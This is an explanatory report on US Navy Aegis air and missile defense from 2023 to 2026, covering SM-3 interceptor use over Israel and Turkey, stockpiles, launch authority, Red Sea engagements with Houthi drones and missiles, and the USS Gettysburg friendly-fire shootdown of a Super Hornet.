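Japan is building two large ships in place of the planned land sites, because at sea the boosters fall in the water. The ships should enter service in March 2028 and March 2029. Their SPY-7 radar comes from the same family as the one planned for the land sites. In March 2026 the system tracked a live target in a test, which Collins says allowed the first complete set of equipment to be shipped to Japan. Once both ships are in service, Japan's eight Aegis destroyers will reportedly return to defending against aircraft and cruise missiles.

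The new ships solve the booster problem, but Japan will have only two of them, so just one will be available whenever the other is in port for repairs. Aegis Ashore was supposed to remove this problem.

### Defending Israel and Turkey, 2024 to 2026

Ships first fired SM-3s in combat on the night of April 13, 2024. Iran launched more than 100 ballistic missiles at Israel, along with drones and cruise missiles, and the destroyers Arleigh Burke and Carney fired between four and seven interceptors. US Central Command said that American forces destroyed at least six ballistic missiles, but that count included one still on its launcher in Yemen.

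The numbers rose quickly after that. Most estimates of SM-3s fired come from the think tank CSIS, in *Did the U.S. Defense of Israel from Missile Attacks Meaningfully Deplete Its…* and *Last Rounds?*. Small Wars Journal reproduces the CSIS figures for 2026.

| Fighting | Iranian ballistic missiles | SM-3s fired |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | More than 100 | 4 to 7 |
| October 1, 2024 | More than 200 | About 12 |
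| June 2025 | About 550, by Israel's count | About 80 |
| February 28 to the April 2026 ceasefire | More than 500 in the first four days | 130 to 250 |

The range for 2026 is wide because CSIS had to estimate it from budget documents, official statements and past use. *U.S. bears brunt of Israel's missile defense, Pentagon assessments show* (2026), a Philadelphia Inquirer report based on Pentagon data, says that ships in the eastern Mediterranean fired more than 100 SM-3s and SM-6s to defend Israel. American forces engaged twice as many Iranian missiles as Israeli forces did. The two countries had agreed beforehand that American ships and the Army's THAAD interceptors would engage most of the ballistic missiles, which let Israel save its own best interceptors.

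The war spread to Turkey in March. *US Navy destroyers are firing top interceptors to bring down Iranian missiles* (2026) reports that destroyers used SM-3s three times in two weeks to stop missiles headed into Turkish airspace. NATO defenses in the eastern Mediterranean shot down a fourth missile on March 30, according to Reuters' *Turkey says NATO defences downed fourth inbound Iranian missile* (2026).

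Collins told Congress that the defenses had saved thousands of lives and were working "exactly as intended". He also reported the first combat use of the Block IIA and said C2BMC had let Aegis engage missiles in the Middle East using remote data. Neither he nor DOT&E gives a hit rate for the SM-3. Over Israel, several systems may fire at the same missile, so it can be hard to tell which one destroyed it. TWZ's *150 THAAD Ballistic Missile Interceptors Fired By U.S. During Iran’s Barrages* reports that the June 2025 fighting raised questions about how effective the SM-3s had been.

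The shots over Turkey are better public evidence because the missiles came one at a time and governments announced the results. They show that the SM-3 can stop a real missile launched without notice to the crew, but they are much weaker evidence of how it performs against a large raid, which is what Israel faced.

### Stocks and production

In October 2024 CSIS thought worries about the supply of SM-3s were somewhat overblown. In June 2025 Admiral James Kilby, then acting head of the Navy, told senators that the Navy was using them at an "alarming rate", according to *U.S. Navy Used Up Missiles at “Alarming Rate” to Defeat Iranian Strikes*. He added that the Navy still had enough.

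CSIS estimates that the United States had 410 SM-3s when the 2026 war began. At two per target, it could engage 205 missiles, or about two fifths of what Iran fired in the first four days. Ships cannot yet reload at sea, so even fewer interceptors are available at any moment. CSIS judged that the remaining interceptors were enough for the war with Iran, but the United States would also need them in a war with China.

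The shortage resulted partly from earlier choices. Under the budget submitted in 2024, the Pentagon planned to buy no more Block IBs and only 12 Block IIAs a year. At that rate, replacing the 80 interceptors fired in June 2025 would take almost seven years. In August 2026, however, the Pentagon gave Raytheon $745 million to build Block IIAs (Singsit, 2026, *Raytheon secures $745m contract for US-Japan SM-3 Block IIA missiles*). It also made seven-year agreements to expand production of SM-3 parts (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with Boeing, RTX to boost production of SM-3 components*).

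The largest order came in October. *Pentagon Awards Raytheon Up to $6.3 Billion for SM-3 Block IB Interceptors* (2026) describes a five-year contract with two optional years. CSIS estimates that an SM-3 costs $28.7 million and that a new order takes about five and a half years to deliver.

Ships are scarce too. At least one ship fired interceptors again on June 7, 2026, when Iran attacked Israel after the ceasefire. According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. European Command Needs Extra Destroyer to Defend Israel*, the head of US European Command asked that summer for a sixth destroyer and warned that without it he might have to choose between defending Israel and keeping enough interceptors for Europe and the United States. More destroyers in the Mediterranean would not necessarily help American bases around the Persian Gulf. Park writes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor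 Inventories* that Navy ships are generally too far away to take over from the Army's Patriot and THAAD batteries.

### Who authorizes a launch

President Bush left the decision to shoot down the satellite to his defense secretary. In an actual attack, the captain normally has the authority to fire an SM-3. In the example without a forward radar, two minutes is hardly enough time to reach a minister and explain the situation. Six and a half minutes may be enough for a regional commander to compare the tracks and decide which ship or site should fire.

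During the first interception over Turkey, on March 4, 2026, service members took "less than 10 minutes" to identify the missile, confirm its path, alert defenses on land and at sea, and launch an interceptor, according to a post on X by NATO spokesman Colonel Martin O'Donnell (Reuters, 2026). If the missile's range was about 1,500 kilometers, the actual time was probably closer to seven minutes, because the SM-3 had to reach it before it fell back into the atmosphere.

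The ambassadors of 32 countries could not have met and voted in that time, so governments must have settled beforehand who could order the shot. The commander of NATO's Air Command raised the alliance's missile defense posture the same day, according to SHAPE's *NATO Increases Alliance-Wide Ballistic Missile Defence Posture* (2026). SpaceWar reports that the allies then agreed to keep it at that level. O'Donnell declined to describe the posture for security reasons, and NATO does not publish its rules of engagement. It is therefore unclear how much authority Air Command gives to the captain of a ship or the officer in charge at an Aegis Ashore site.

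A commander may also need national permission to fire in defense of an ally. An American official told Al-Monitor (2026) that US forces acted in self-defense when they fired on June 7. Several hundred American military personnel were in Israel at the time. A commander who can justify a shot as protecting American forces may not need separate permission to defend the host country.

Ships and batteries also have to coordinate their shots. Without coordination, two ships can waste interceptors on the same missile, or let it through because each left it to the other. DOT&E lists engagement coordination among the five main challenges for American missile defense. An agreement like the one with Israel helps because it assigns most of the work before the attack, but commanders still have to assign individual missiles to ships and batteries during a raid.

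Public accounts do not give the engagement setting the ships used. A narrow Auto-Special rule would be less dangerous against ballistic missiles than against aircraft, because airliners do not fly at an altitude of 100 kilometers and a ballistic path is hard to mistake for anything harmless. It would also usually be less necessary, because the crew has minutes to decide. The crew might need it in a large raid, but the computer could then use up the ship's SM-3s in a few minutes on missiles that would have landed in the desert.

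## Destroyers under missile and drone attack, 2023 to 2026

USS Carney's crew had been fighting in the Red Sea for six months when the ship helped defend Israel against Iranian missiles in April 2024. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, were firing drones and missiles at ships there to press for an end to Israel's war in Gaza. Carney's first battle, on October 19, 2023, lasted about ten hours.

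### Carney's first battle

Carney's crew expected an ordinary deployment when the ship left Florida on September 27. On October 18, eleven days after Hamas attacked Israel, the ship headed for the Middle East, according to Stancy in *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*. Vice Admiral McLane, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, said in a 2024 speech that the ship fired at its first targets 36 hours after passing through the Suez Canal (*SWOBOSS Keynote Transcript from SNA National 2024*).

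The fighting began at about 4 p.m. local time. A voice on the loudspeakers told sailors to "clear the weatherdecks", the open decks where a missile launch could injure them. Justin Parker, a radar technician, told the U.S. Navy that he was in his sleeping quarters and had never heard that order before. Then he heard missiles leaving the ship and the 5-inch gun firing, and he knew no live-fire drill was scheduled. The fighting lasted until about 2 a.m. The Navy's account does not give times for the shots in between.

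By the Navy's later count, Carney shot down 15 drones and four land-attack cruise missiles. The Pentagon's spokesman had first announced three cruise missiles and "several" drones. A day later, TWZ's *USS Carney Shot Down More Missiles, Drones Over Longer Period* reported an official's count of four cruise missiles and 19 drones. The official may have given the combined total of 15 drones and four missiles as the number of drones.

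Nineteen targets in ten hours is an average of one every 32 minutes, although some probably came close together. The crew fired the 5-inch gun at one cruise missile flying at 350 knots, or 180 meters per second. McLane called this the first time a ship had used that gun against a cruise missile in combat.

Task & Purpose's *Sailors on USS Carney recall tense night of combat* describes the Houthis as taking aim at Carney. That is doubtful, at least for the cruise missiles, because land-attack missiles are built to hit fixed targets. McLane also said in C4ISRNet's *US Navy updating tactics for sensors, weapons based on Houthi attacks* (2024) that ships shot down the first drones and missiles at long range. A crew has more time to deal with a missile flying past than with one coming straight at the ship.

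### Anti-ship ballistic missiles and larger attacks

The attacks became harder to stop in late January 2024, according to McLane (2025), *Status of the Force Address as delivered*. Before then, the Houthis had mostly used cheap drones and cruise missiles at irregular intervals. Afterward they used anti-ship ballistic missiles and sent drones to roam assigned areas.

An anti-ship ballistic missile falls on its target at high speed, like other ballistic missiles, but has to hit a ship that may have moved since the launch. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said on 60 Minutes that the Houthis were the first to use one. Fabey's *In Red Sea, US Navy battles missiles, unmanned threats, and misinformation campaign* reports that the destroyer Laboon was the first US Navy ship to engage a ballistic missile in combat.

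These missiles give little warning when they come from nearby. The earlier formula for a ballistic missile's flight time assumed a launch angle of 45 degrees. For any launch angle θ, it becomes

T = √(2R tan θ ÷ g)

A missile fired at 45 degrees from 100 kilometers away arrives after about 143 seconds. One fired at 20 degrees arrives after 86 seconds, because it flies a lower path and needs about a quarter more speed to cover the same distance.

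If the ship needs 20 seconds to get a firm track on the faster missile, and the captain wants to hit it at least 15 seconds before impact, the interceptor must reach it about 18 kilometers from the ship. An interceptor averaging 800 meters per second takes 23 seconds to get there, which leaves the crew 28 seconds to decide and fire. McLane estimated that a destroyer in the Red Sea might have 60 to 90 seconds between the launch of a missile and the moment it had to shoot it down.

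The Houthis also launched more weapons at once. Carney shot down 14 drones on December 16, 2023. In June 2024, Captain Marvin Scott, who led the air wing on the carrier Eisenhower, said the Houthis had started with simple drones and were now trying to coordinate different kinds of attack (Fabey, *US Navy officials note Houthi ability to adapt tactics*).

The most complex attack with published numbers came on November 11, 2024, as the destroyer Spruance sailed south through the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. McLane said the crew engaged three anti-ship ballistic missiles on low paths, three anti-ship cruise missiles and seven drones. None hit the ship.

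### The missile that got within a mile of Gravely

At about 11:30 p.m. on January 30, 2024, the Houthis fired one anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea. CENTCOM (2024), the American command for the Middle East, announced that the destroyer Gravely had shot it down, but didn't say how close the missile had come. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that it came within a nautical mile before the ship stopped it with Phalanx, the short-range gun that is its last defense.

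A missile traveling at 300 meters per second reaches a ship one nautical mile away in about 6 seconds. Destroyers had intercepted earlier missiles at eight miles or more, according to TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. At the same speed, a missile takes more than 40 seconds to cover that distance.

A defense official would not tell Military Times why Gravely's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile, but denied that the Houthis had become more sophisticated. Bertrand reported in *Inside the US Navy's frontline fight against the Houthis* that Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the carrier group, said the Navy was investigating. The radar may have found the missile late, an interceptor may have missed, or someone may have mistaken the missile for clutter.

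In CSIS's *Operations in the Red Sea* (2024), Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, who set the Navy's requirements for surface warships, explains that Aegis ships have several layers of defense so that one can stop what another misses. Phalanx did that here, but Gravely had no other interceptors or guns to fall back on if it missed. It is worrying that a single missile got this close without a dozen other targets to distract the crew.

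### What crews said about time, fatigue and clutter

Commander Jeremy Robertson, Carney's captain, told reporters that dealing with an anti-ship ballistic missile took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish. He probably meant the time to decide and fire, since McLane's figure of 60 to 90 seconds was counted from when the Houthis launched the missile. Calfee and Rowe's specialists thought a balanced officer might need up to 20 seconds for one decision, so Carney's officers would not have had time for two such decisions in a row.

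Ziezulewicz (2025) interviewed several current and former officers, most of them anonymously, for *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*. One said that crews were under high stress the whole time they were in the area. Gravely and the other destroyers near Eisenhower had gone months without a port call when Bertrand visited in February 2024.

McLane saw the crew's dedication as a strength. He said sailors on Spruance did not want to hand over their watch and came back afterward to check on the next team. But sailors who do this get less rest. If Calfee and Rowe's specialists were right that tired officers make more mistakes but hardly slow down, the steady pace could make those mistakes hard for the rest of the team to notice.

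Drones were slower than missiles but harder to identify. A serving officer told Ziezulewicz that he would recognize a missile by its speed and its origin in Yemen, whereas drones "just act like airplanes". Crews need more time to examine a drone than a missile, and they usually have it. This supports giving the computer more authority against fast missiles than against slow aircraft, as in Scharre's example of a ship with different settings for each.

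Radar clutter was another problem. A former destroyer captain described long lines that appear on the display as though something were heading for the ship at 780 knots, then vanish. Sailors learn to remove these false tracks, but they can also remove a real one by mistake. "You could end up dropping a missile", he said. To prevent this, the crew has to adjust the radar for the exact location, the temperature and the sand in the air.

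The computer could make the opposite mistake and fire at a false track. The hypothetical missile rule described earlier has the ship fire at low objects approaching at more than 250 meters per second. If clutter produced a low track approaching at 780 knots, or about 400 meters per second, it would meet that rule. Operators who had learned to ignore such tracks would avoid wasting an interceptor, but they might also ignore a real missile.

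The same captain said that ships' systems often failed and that crew members who had trained together rarely all deployed together. He thought the Navy had been lucky that no ship had been hit. He had commanded the same kind of ship, so his opinion deserves some weight, but he was watching from afar. Bradley Martin, a retired officer who spoke under his own name, thought the crews were mostly handling the engagements correctly.

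### Who gave the order to fire

In a January 2026 talk, *"Status of the Force" speech as delivered*, McLane describes one shot step by step. At 3 a.m. on December 24, 2024, the anti-air warfare coordinator on the destroyer The Sullivans detected the launch of a ballistic missile from Yemen toward Israel. The tactical action officer (TAO) called the captain to the combat information center (CIC), who arrived with his second-in-command about 30 seconds later.

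Meanwhile, the team checked the systems, prepared the weapons and confirmed that it had authority to fire. The order to engage came after a last check, along with the words "FIS green", which meant that the Fire Inhibit Switch now allowed the ship to fire. An interceptor launched moments later. Both tracks disappeared from the screens, and the TAO received a message that the interceptor had probably destroyed the missile.

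The crew therefore kept the key on red until it wanted to fire, as the sailors at Dahlgren had in Scharre's demonstration. Someone also gave an order to engage, so the crew was not relying on Auto-Special for this shot.

If Carney's crew had only nine to 20 seconds for the whole engagement, it could not have waited 30 seconds for the captain. Robertson said he needed complete confidence in his TAOs, his watch teams and the ship's systems, and that the crew used pre-planned responses. This suggests that he had authorized his TAOs to fire without him, though he did not say so directly.

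It is much less clear how often crews let the computer fire. Robertson said the ship's people and systems had to "make sure that the ship is protecting itself", which could equally describe Auto-Special or a crew firing in Semi-Auto. His range of nine to 20 seconds does not show which mode crews used either, because it lies between the rough times from Dahlgren of five seconds for Auto-Special and 20 for a Semi-Auto shot. Auto SM might also be fast enough.

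The Navy has not released the doctrine statements that its ships used in the Red Sea or said how many shots the computer fired without a human order. The setting Gravely used is also unknown. Phalanx can find a target and fire by itself once the crew allows it to, so the gun may have fired automatically even if the ship's missiles needed a human order to launch.

### Missiles and shells fired

The Navy gave its most detailed count in January 2025, after 15 months of fighting. The figures in this table come from *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* (Ziezulewicz, 2025).

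| Weapon | Number fired |
|---|---|
| SM-2 | 120 |
| SM-6 | 80 |
| SM-3 and Evolved SeaSparrow together | 20 |
| 5-inch gun shells | 160 |

The Navy fired more air defense missiles in 15 months than in the previous 30 years, according to Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles*. The SM-3s in that total probably include those that ships fired to protect Israel. By the end of the 15 months, American ships, aircraft and submarines had together engaged more than 400 Houthi drones and missiles.

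*Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) reports that ships fired 220 missiles and 160 shells in 380 separate engagements. The number of engagements may be a mistake, because it exactly equals the total number of missiles and shells. It would also mean that ships fired an average of one missile or shell per engagement, but McLane said they had used about two rounds for each incoming missile.

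Carney fired 71 missiles in 55 engagements, about 1.3 per engagement. It also used its gun, and a slow drone may have needed only one interceptor. A crew with little time may launch a second interceptor at a missile before it knows whether the first has hit, so firing two does not mean that the first missed.

Public totals for the rest of 2025 are less complete. McLane said in January 2026 that 35 ships had taken part in the Red Sea fighting, which had ended, and that no sailor had been hurt, but he did not update the missile count. Responsible Statecraft estimates that ships fired 150 SM-6s and at least 100 SM-2s in defense of Israel in June 2025. It calls part of this estimate a guess, but if the SM-6 figure is roughly right, ships fired more SM-6s in twelve days than in 15 months of fighting the Houthis.

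### The cost of shooting down cheap drones

Critics told Pyle that the Navy was firing million-dollar missiles at drones that cost a hundred thousand dollars, and he replied, "that's true." At those prices, firing two missiles at one drone costs 20 times as much as the drone.

But the captain also has to consider what the drone could hit. Suppose that replacing a destroyer costs $2 billion. Firing two $1 million missiles is worth the money if the drone would otherwise have more than a

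2,000,000 ÷ 2,000,000,000 = 0.001

chance, or one in a thousand, of destroying the ship. This does not even count the crew of more than 300.

McLane similarly said his captains were not worried about cost and should not be, because they had other things to think about, "like what's for breakfast."

Firing missiles at an approaching drone is the right choice for a ship's captain, but less so for the Navy as a whole, which has to keep buying missiles. An analyst told Navy Times that the ships were using up a limited supply. Each ship's own supply is limited too. If a destroyer carries 90 air defense missiles and fires two at each drone, 45 drones will use up all of them, and the ship will have to leave to reload even if it shot down every drone. At $100,000 each, those drones would cost the attacker $4.5 million.

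The Navy has therefore tried to use cheaper weapons against easier targets. McLane said in 2025 that crews increasingly used guns, electronic countermeasures, helicopters and jets. When the destroyer O'Kane fired its 5-inch gun at drones threatening a merchant convoy, off-duty sailors helped carry more shells to the loader.

By January 2026, four ships in the carrier Theodore Roosevelt's group had deployed with additional weapons against drones: Longbow Hellfire missiles, small Coyote interceptors and high-speed shells for the 5-inch gun. McLane said that Longbow Hellfire had needed only software changes to hit aircraft. Lasers would use no missiles, but he told the same audience in 2025 that he was dissatisfied with their progress for the second year running. Engineers still had to solve problems such as air turbulence and large attacks.

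### From combat recordings to new tactics and software

Aegis records what its sensors detect and what the crew does, as it did on Vincennes in 1988. Admiral James Kilby, while he was the Navy's second-in-command, recalled that as a young officer he mailed these recordings home on tape and waited months for the results. By then, the crew had usually forgotten the details of what it had done.

Ships in the Red Sea sent the data home over a network. Mason's captain sent about five terabytes from one deployment, according to USNI News' *Red Sea Combat Experience Helping Refine Surface Warfare Education, Say Navy Leaders* (2024). Eckstein (2024) reports in *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* that each crew also sent a "storyboard" of the engagement as it had experienced it. Specialists from the Navy's surface warfare development center compared this with the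 recordings, working with Navy laboratories, the Applied Physics Laboratory and Lockheed Martin.

They told the crew what had gone well, how the Houthis' behavior was changing and how to adjust the ship's equipment. McLane said the recordings were necessary because "human memory is fallible." Several people aboard Vincennes remembered an airliner descending toward them, but the tapes showed that it had climbed the whole time.

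The first analysis took about 40 days. By January 2025, McLane said, an analysis took 48 hours, plus a little longer for final checks. Ships had used this process 55 times in 15 months, according to Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025).

The analysts could also help before a battle. Sailors on the destroyer Stockdale used threat analysis from shore at least three times in the six to nine hours before the ship went into danger, according to the deputy head of US Central Command in Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025).

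Software changes took longer than advice because programmers had to write and test any fix after the 48-hour analysis. By March 2024, five months after Carney's first battle, some destroyers in the region had new Aegis software to help against drones. The carrier Abraham Lincoln's group had tested changes before the Navy sent them to ships in the Middle East. The Navy could do this quickly because several years earlier it had created a process for small updates that did not have to wait for the next major baseline.

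Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, who ran the development center, said the changes brought "a significant increase in capability", but declined to describe them, citing security. The changes could have improved the radar's filtering, the displays or the logic that determines when Aegis fires. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the updates gave the computer more authority.

Programmers in Virginia were also updating the software for Phalanx and other defensive weapons, according to WHRO's *Programmers at Dam Neck aid Norfolk-based ships in the Red Sea*.

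Some lessons did not require new software. Crews sometimes had to learn which buttons to press in a particular situation, and specialists sometimes flew out to make sure a ship had loaded its software correctly. The Navy added scenarios based on real Houthi attacks to its training exercises and kept a "Red Sea Syllabus" for ships about to deploy. Robertson left USS Carney to teach at the development center.

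This was a big improvement on waiting months for tapes, but most of the evidence that it made the ships safer comes from the people who ran it. The Navy has not published hit rates from before and after the changes. The cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in December 2024, more than a year after the analysts started work.

### The war with Iran

The Navy used many of these lessons when the United States went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. The destroyer Frank E. Petersen Jr. had reached the Middle East in late January with the carrier Abraham Lincoln. The destroyer was in charge of air and missile defense for the carrier group, according to Seapower Magazine's *USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. returns to Hawaii from 10-month deployment* (2026). Its crew therefore had to coordinate the group's defense as well as protect their own ship.

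Hlad (2026) reports in *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home* that the destroyer spent 40 days in combat and held off scores of Iranian missiles and drones. The fighting lasted about that long before the April ceasefire. "Scores" means at least 40, so the average was at least one a day, but no public record shows how many arrived together. In April the ship also sailed through the Strait of Hormuz to support a blockade and help look for mines.

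Spruance returned to the region with the same group. It destroyed twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during this deployment, according to *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026). That is 16 targets in a whole deployment, compared with 13 in the single attack of November 2024. Spruance faced far fewer weapons per day, but the war may still have been more dangerous for the ship because Iran could have used better missiles than the Houthis.

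Spruance also launched dozens of Tomahawk cruise missiles at Iran between February and August. Tomahawks and interceptors share the same launcher, so a ship that carries more Tomahawks has room for fewer interceptors to defend itself.

The long deployments were hard on the crews. Petersen spent 300 days at sea and Spruance 357. Ellis-Jones (2026) reports in *Destroyer That Has Been Deployed Longer Than Any Since WWII Returns Home* that Spruance's deployment was the longest by a destroyer since the Second World War. Nieberg (2026) writes in *USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. comes home after 10 months at sea* that Congress and the press were asking about living conditions and mental health on Abraham Lincoln. The head of the Navy told sailors to expect future deployments of at least ten months, up from the usual seven.

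### Were these saturation raids?

In a saturation raid, more missiles arrive together than the defenders can engage in the time available. The number arriving together therefore matters more than the total over a campaign.

| Attack | Weapons | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Carney, October 19, 2023 | 15 drones, 4 cruise missiles | About 10 hours |
| Carney, December 16, 2023 | 14 drones | Not published |
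| Gravely, January 30, 2024 | 1 cruise missile | Single missile |
| Spruance, November 11, 2024 | 3 ballistic missiles, 3 cruise missiles, 7 drones | Not published |
| Soviet plan for attacking a carrier | 70 or more missiles | 1 to 2 minutes |

Carney's first battle lasted ten hours. Even if each engagement took 40 seconds, the crew would have needed less than 13 minutes to fire once at all 19 targets, so the battle was very different from a saturation raid.

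The attack on Spruance came closest. The seven drones were probably easier to handle than the six missiles, since a drone flying at 50 meters per second takes more than eight minutes to cover the last 25 kilometers. The missiles could have been a serious problem if they all arrived within two minutes of each other. At 40 seconds per engagement, a crew firing manually could have engaged only three of them. In Semi-Auto, at 20 seconds each, it could have engaged all six, but only once. If the missiles arrived over ten minutes, even a crew firing manually could have fired at each of them twice.

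The attack may have saturated a crew working manually, but it was far too small to saturate the equipment. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, Spruance's three illuminators can support about 45 shots in two minutes.

It is tempting to conclude from the Navy's record that its ships would also survive a much larger raid. Suppose the Houthis aimed 100 weapons at warships and none hit. The true chance of a hit could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent for each weapon. At that rate, a ship would stop a raid of twelve about 69 percent of the time, but a raid of 70 only

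0.97⁷⁰ ≈ 0.12

or 12 percent of the time. A carrier group would have several ships to share the work, but they would have to deal with all 70 missiles in a minute or two, and the crews in the Red Sea never had to do anything close to that.

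## USS Gettysburg and the loss of a US Navy fighter, 2024

Early on December 22, 2024, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets from USS Harry S. Truman, the carrier the cruiser was there to protect. The first missile destroyed one jet seconds after its two aviators ejected, and the second missed the other jet by about 100 feet. The crew thought the jets were Houthi cruise missiles. The attack they faced was smaller than a saturation raid. The carrier group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones, according to a US official quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

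The Navy published its 152-page investigation a year later, after blacking out names, punishments and many of the conclusions. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the loss to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior may be making a mistake.

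### A cruiser that was often away from its group

Gettysburg ran air defense for the carrier group, but the cruiser and Truman spent nearly 60 percent of their time at sea apart, according to Air Force Times (2025). Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It rejoined the group in the Red Sea on December 18.

The ships had also trained together less than planned. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of oilers on the East Coast cut a 10-day group exercise to two days. An official in the group told investigators, "We never really got a chance to learn from the integration", and said that when something did not work, they had no time to try another way.

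Gettysburg took no part in planning the group's first strike on the Houthis, on the evening of December 21. The air wing's air defense plan lacked full approval from the group's air and missile defense commander and did not reach every unit. Members of the cruiser's combat information center (CIC) team did not understand when the strike would take place or how the aircraft would return. Not knowing the return plan was especially dangerous, because a crew that has the return route and time knows where and when to expect friendly jets.

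### How the fighters came to look like cruise missiles

The investigation gives times in Zulu, or Greenwich time, three hours behind the Red Sea. Truman launched the strike at about 5 p.m. Zulu. The Houthis responded sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change surprised him and that he called his superiors to voice concern. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* that the group's ships and aircraft defended themselves for several hours.

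When the defending jets were ordered back to the carrier, a new team was taking over the watch in Gettysburg's combat information center. The ship's helicopter was landing, and the crew had to reduce the SPY-1 radar's coverage until shortly before the shots, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The E-2D radar aircraft overhead might have made up for the reduced coverage, but it had trouble with its radar.

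People on Gettysburg came to believe, wrongly, that all friendly aircraft had landed, so anything still approaching would have seemed suspicious. The ship's screens showed two jets as "unknown", and the CIC team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

An unnamed source quoted in The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet* (2024) puts one of the jets about 10 miles from the carrier. A cruise missile flying at 300 meters per second would cover that distance in about a minute, which helps explain why the crew hurried. However, investigators thought that people across the group had enough time to prevent the mistake.

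### Faults in IFF, Link 16 and CEC

Besides IFF, a cruiser can identify a friendly jet through Link 16, a data link on which aircraft report their position and identity. Both systems had been failing on Gettysburg for weeks.

The Link 16 data link was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. Zulu, so it had been working again for more than two hours when the ship fired. Investigators still listed a problem with the position reports among the ship's deficiencies.

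The IFF faults were intermittent. Old replies stayed on the display, while replies in Mode 5, an encrypted military mode, sometimes did not appear. Replies also failed to match up with tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which removed one of that network's protections against mistaken identity.

Gettysburg was the first cruiser of its class to complete a deep modernization, which included its air defense equipment, according to The War Zone. But early in the deployment, the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the system that the ship used to work with other units, Business Insider reports. The problems affected identification, tracking and the coordination of weapons.

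Broken IFF is much less dangerous if the crew knows about it. Suppose a crew thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an unknown track is a missile. If working IFF fails to get a reply from only 2 percent of friendly aircraft, and missiles never reply, a missing reply raises the chance of a missile to

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.85

or 85 percent. If a fault makes the ship miss half of all friendly replies, the chance is only

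0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 0.18

or 18 percent. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will be far too confident that it is looking at a missile. On Gettysburg, the people on watch did not know that IFF was failing, because nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command.

### Two missiles in about a minute

The first missile launched at about 11:25 p.m. Zulu. The crew of the first jet, a fighter equipped to refuel others, saw it rise and assumed it was going after a drone. Then the missile turned toward them, and they ejected.

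The second crew had just taken fuel from that jet. They saw it explode and saw another missile coming toward them. The pilot lit the afterburners to gain speed, and both aviators prepared to eject. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two plane lengths behind them.

At 11:25 the group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the display had previously shown as a missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer supervising the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, although the Navy has a code word for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet". The War Zone reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

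Investigators concluded that the admiral in charge of the carrier group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. This would have been difficult, because the admiral had only about a minute between the shots to recognize the mistake and get an order to the cruiser. A five-minute delay is harder to excuse, especially since Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly jet. The ship did not fire at it, but the public accounts do not explain why.

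There is less evidence that anyone objected before the first shot. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs or failing to voice concerns. A Navy helicopter commander who saw the missile told investigators that there was no warning before the launch.

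It is also unclear whether the crew tried to stop the second missile in flight. AP reports that the ship stopped it shortly before impact. The aviators said it flew past them and exploded in the water, which does not sound like the midair destruction that Scharre saw when a crew aborted a simulated missile. Both accounts could be right if someone on Gettysburg cut off the missile's guidance, but that is a guess.

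### Which steps were automatic

| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Detect and track the jets | The radar and the Aegis computers |
| Collect IFF replies and match them to tracks | Aegis and CEC, with faults |
| Label the jets "unknown" | Not public, but new tracks start with this label |
| Conclude that they were cruise missiles | The CIC team |
| Decide to fire | The captain |
| Guide the missiles | Aegis |

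The Navy has not published the engagement setting. Investigators treated the shots as the captain's decisions, which suggests the system was in Manual, Semi-Auto or Auto SM rather than Auto-Special.

On Vincennes in 1988, the computer had the airliner's correct code and altitude, but crew members passed on wrong reports. On Gettysburg, the equipment failed to show that the jets were friendly. It was still the crew who concluded that the jets were missiles, because an "unknown" label does not mean "hostile".

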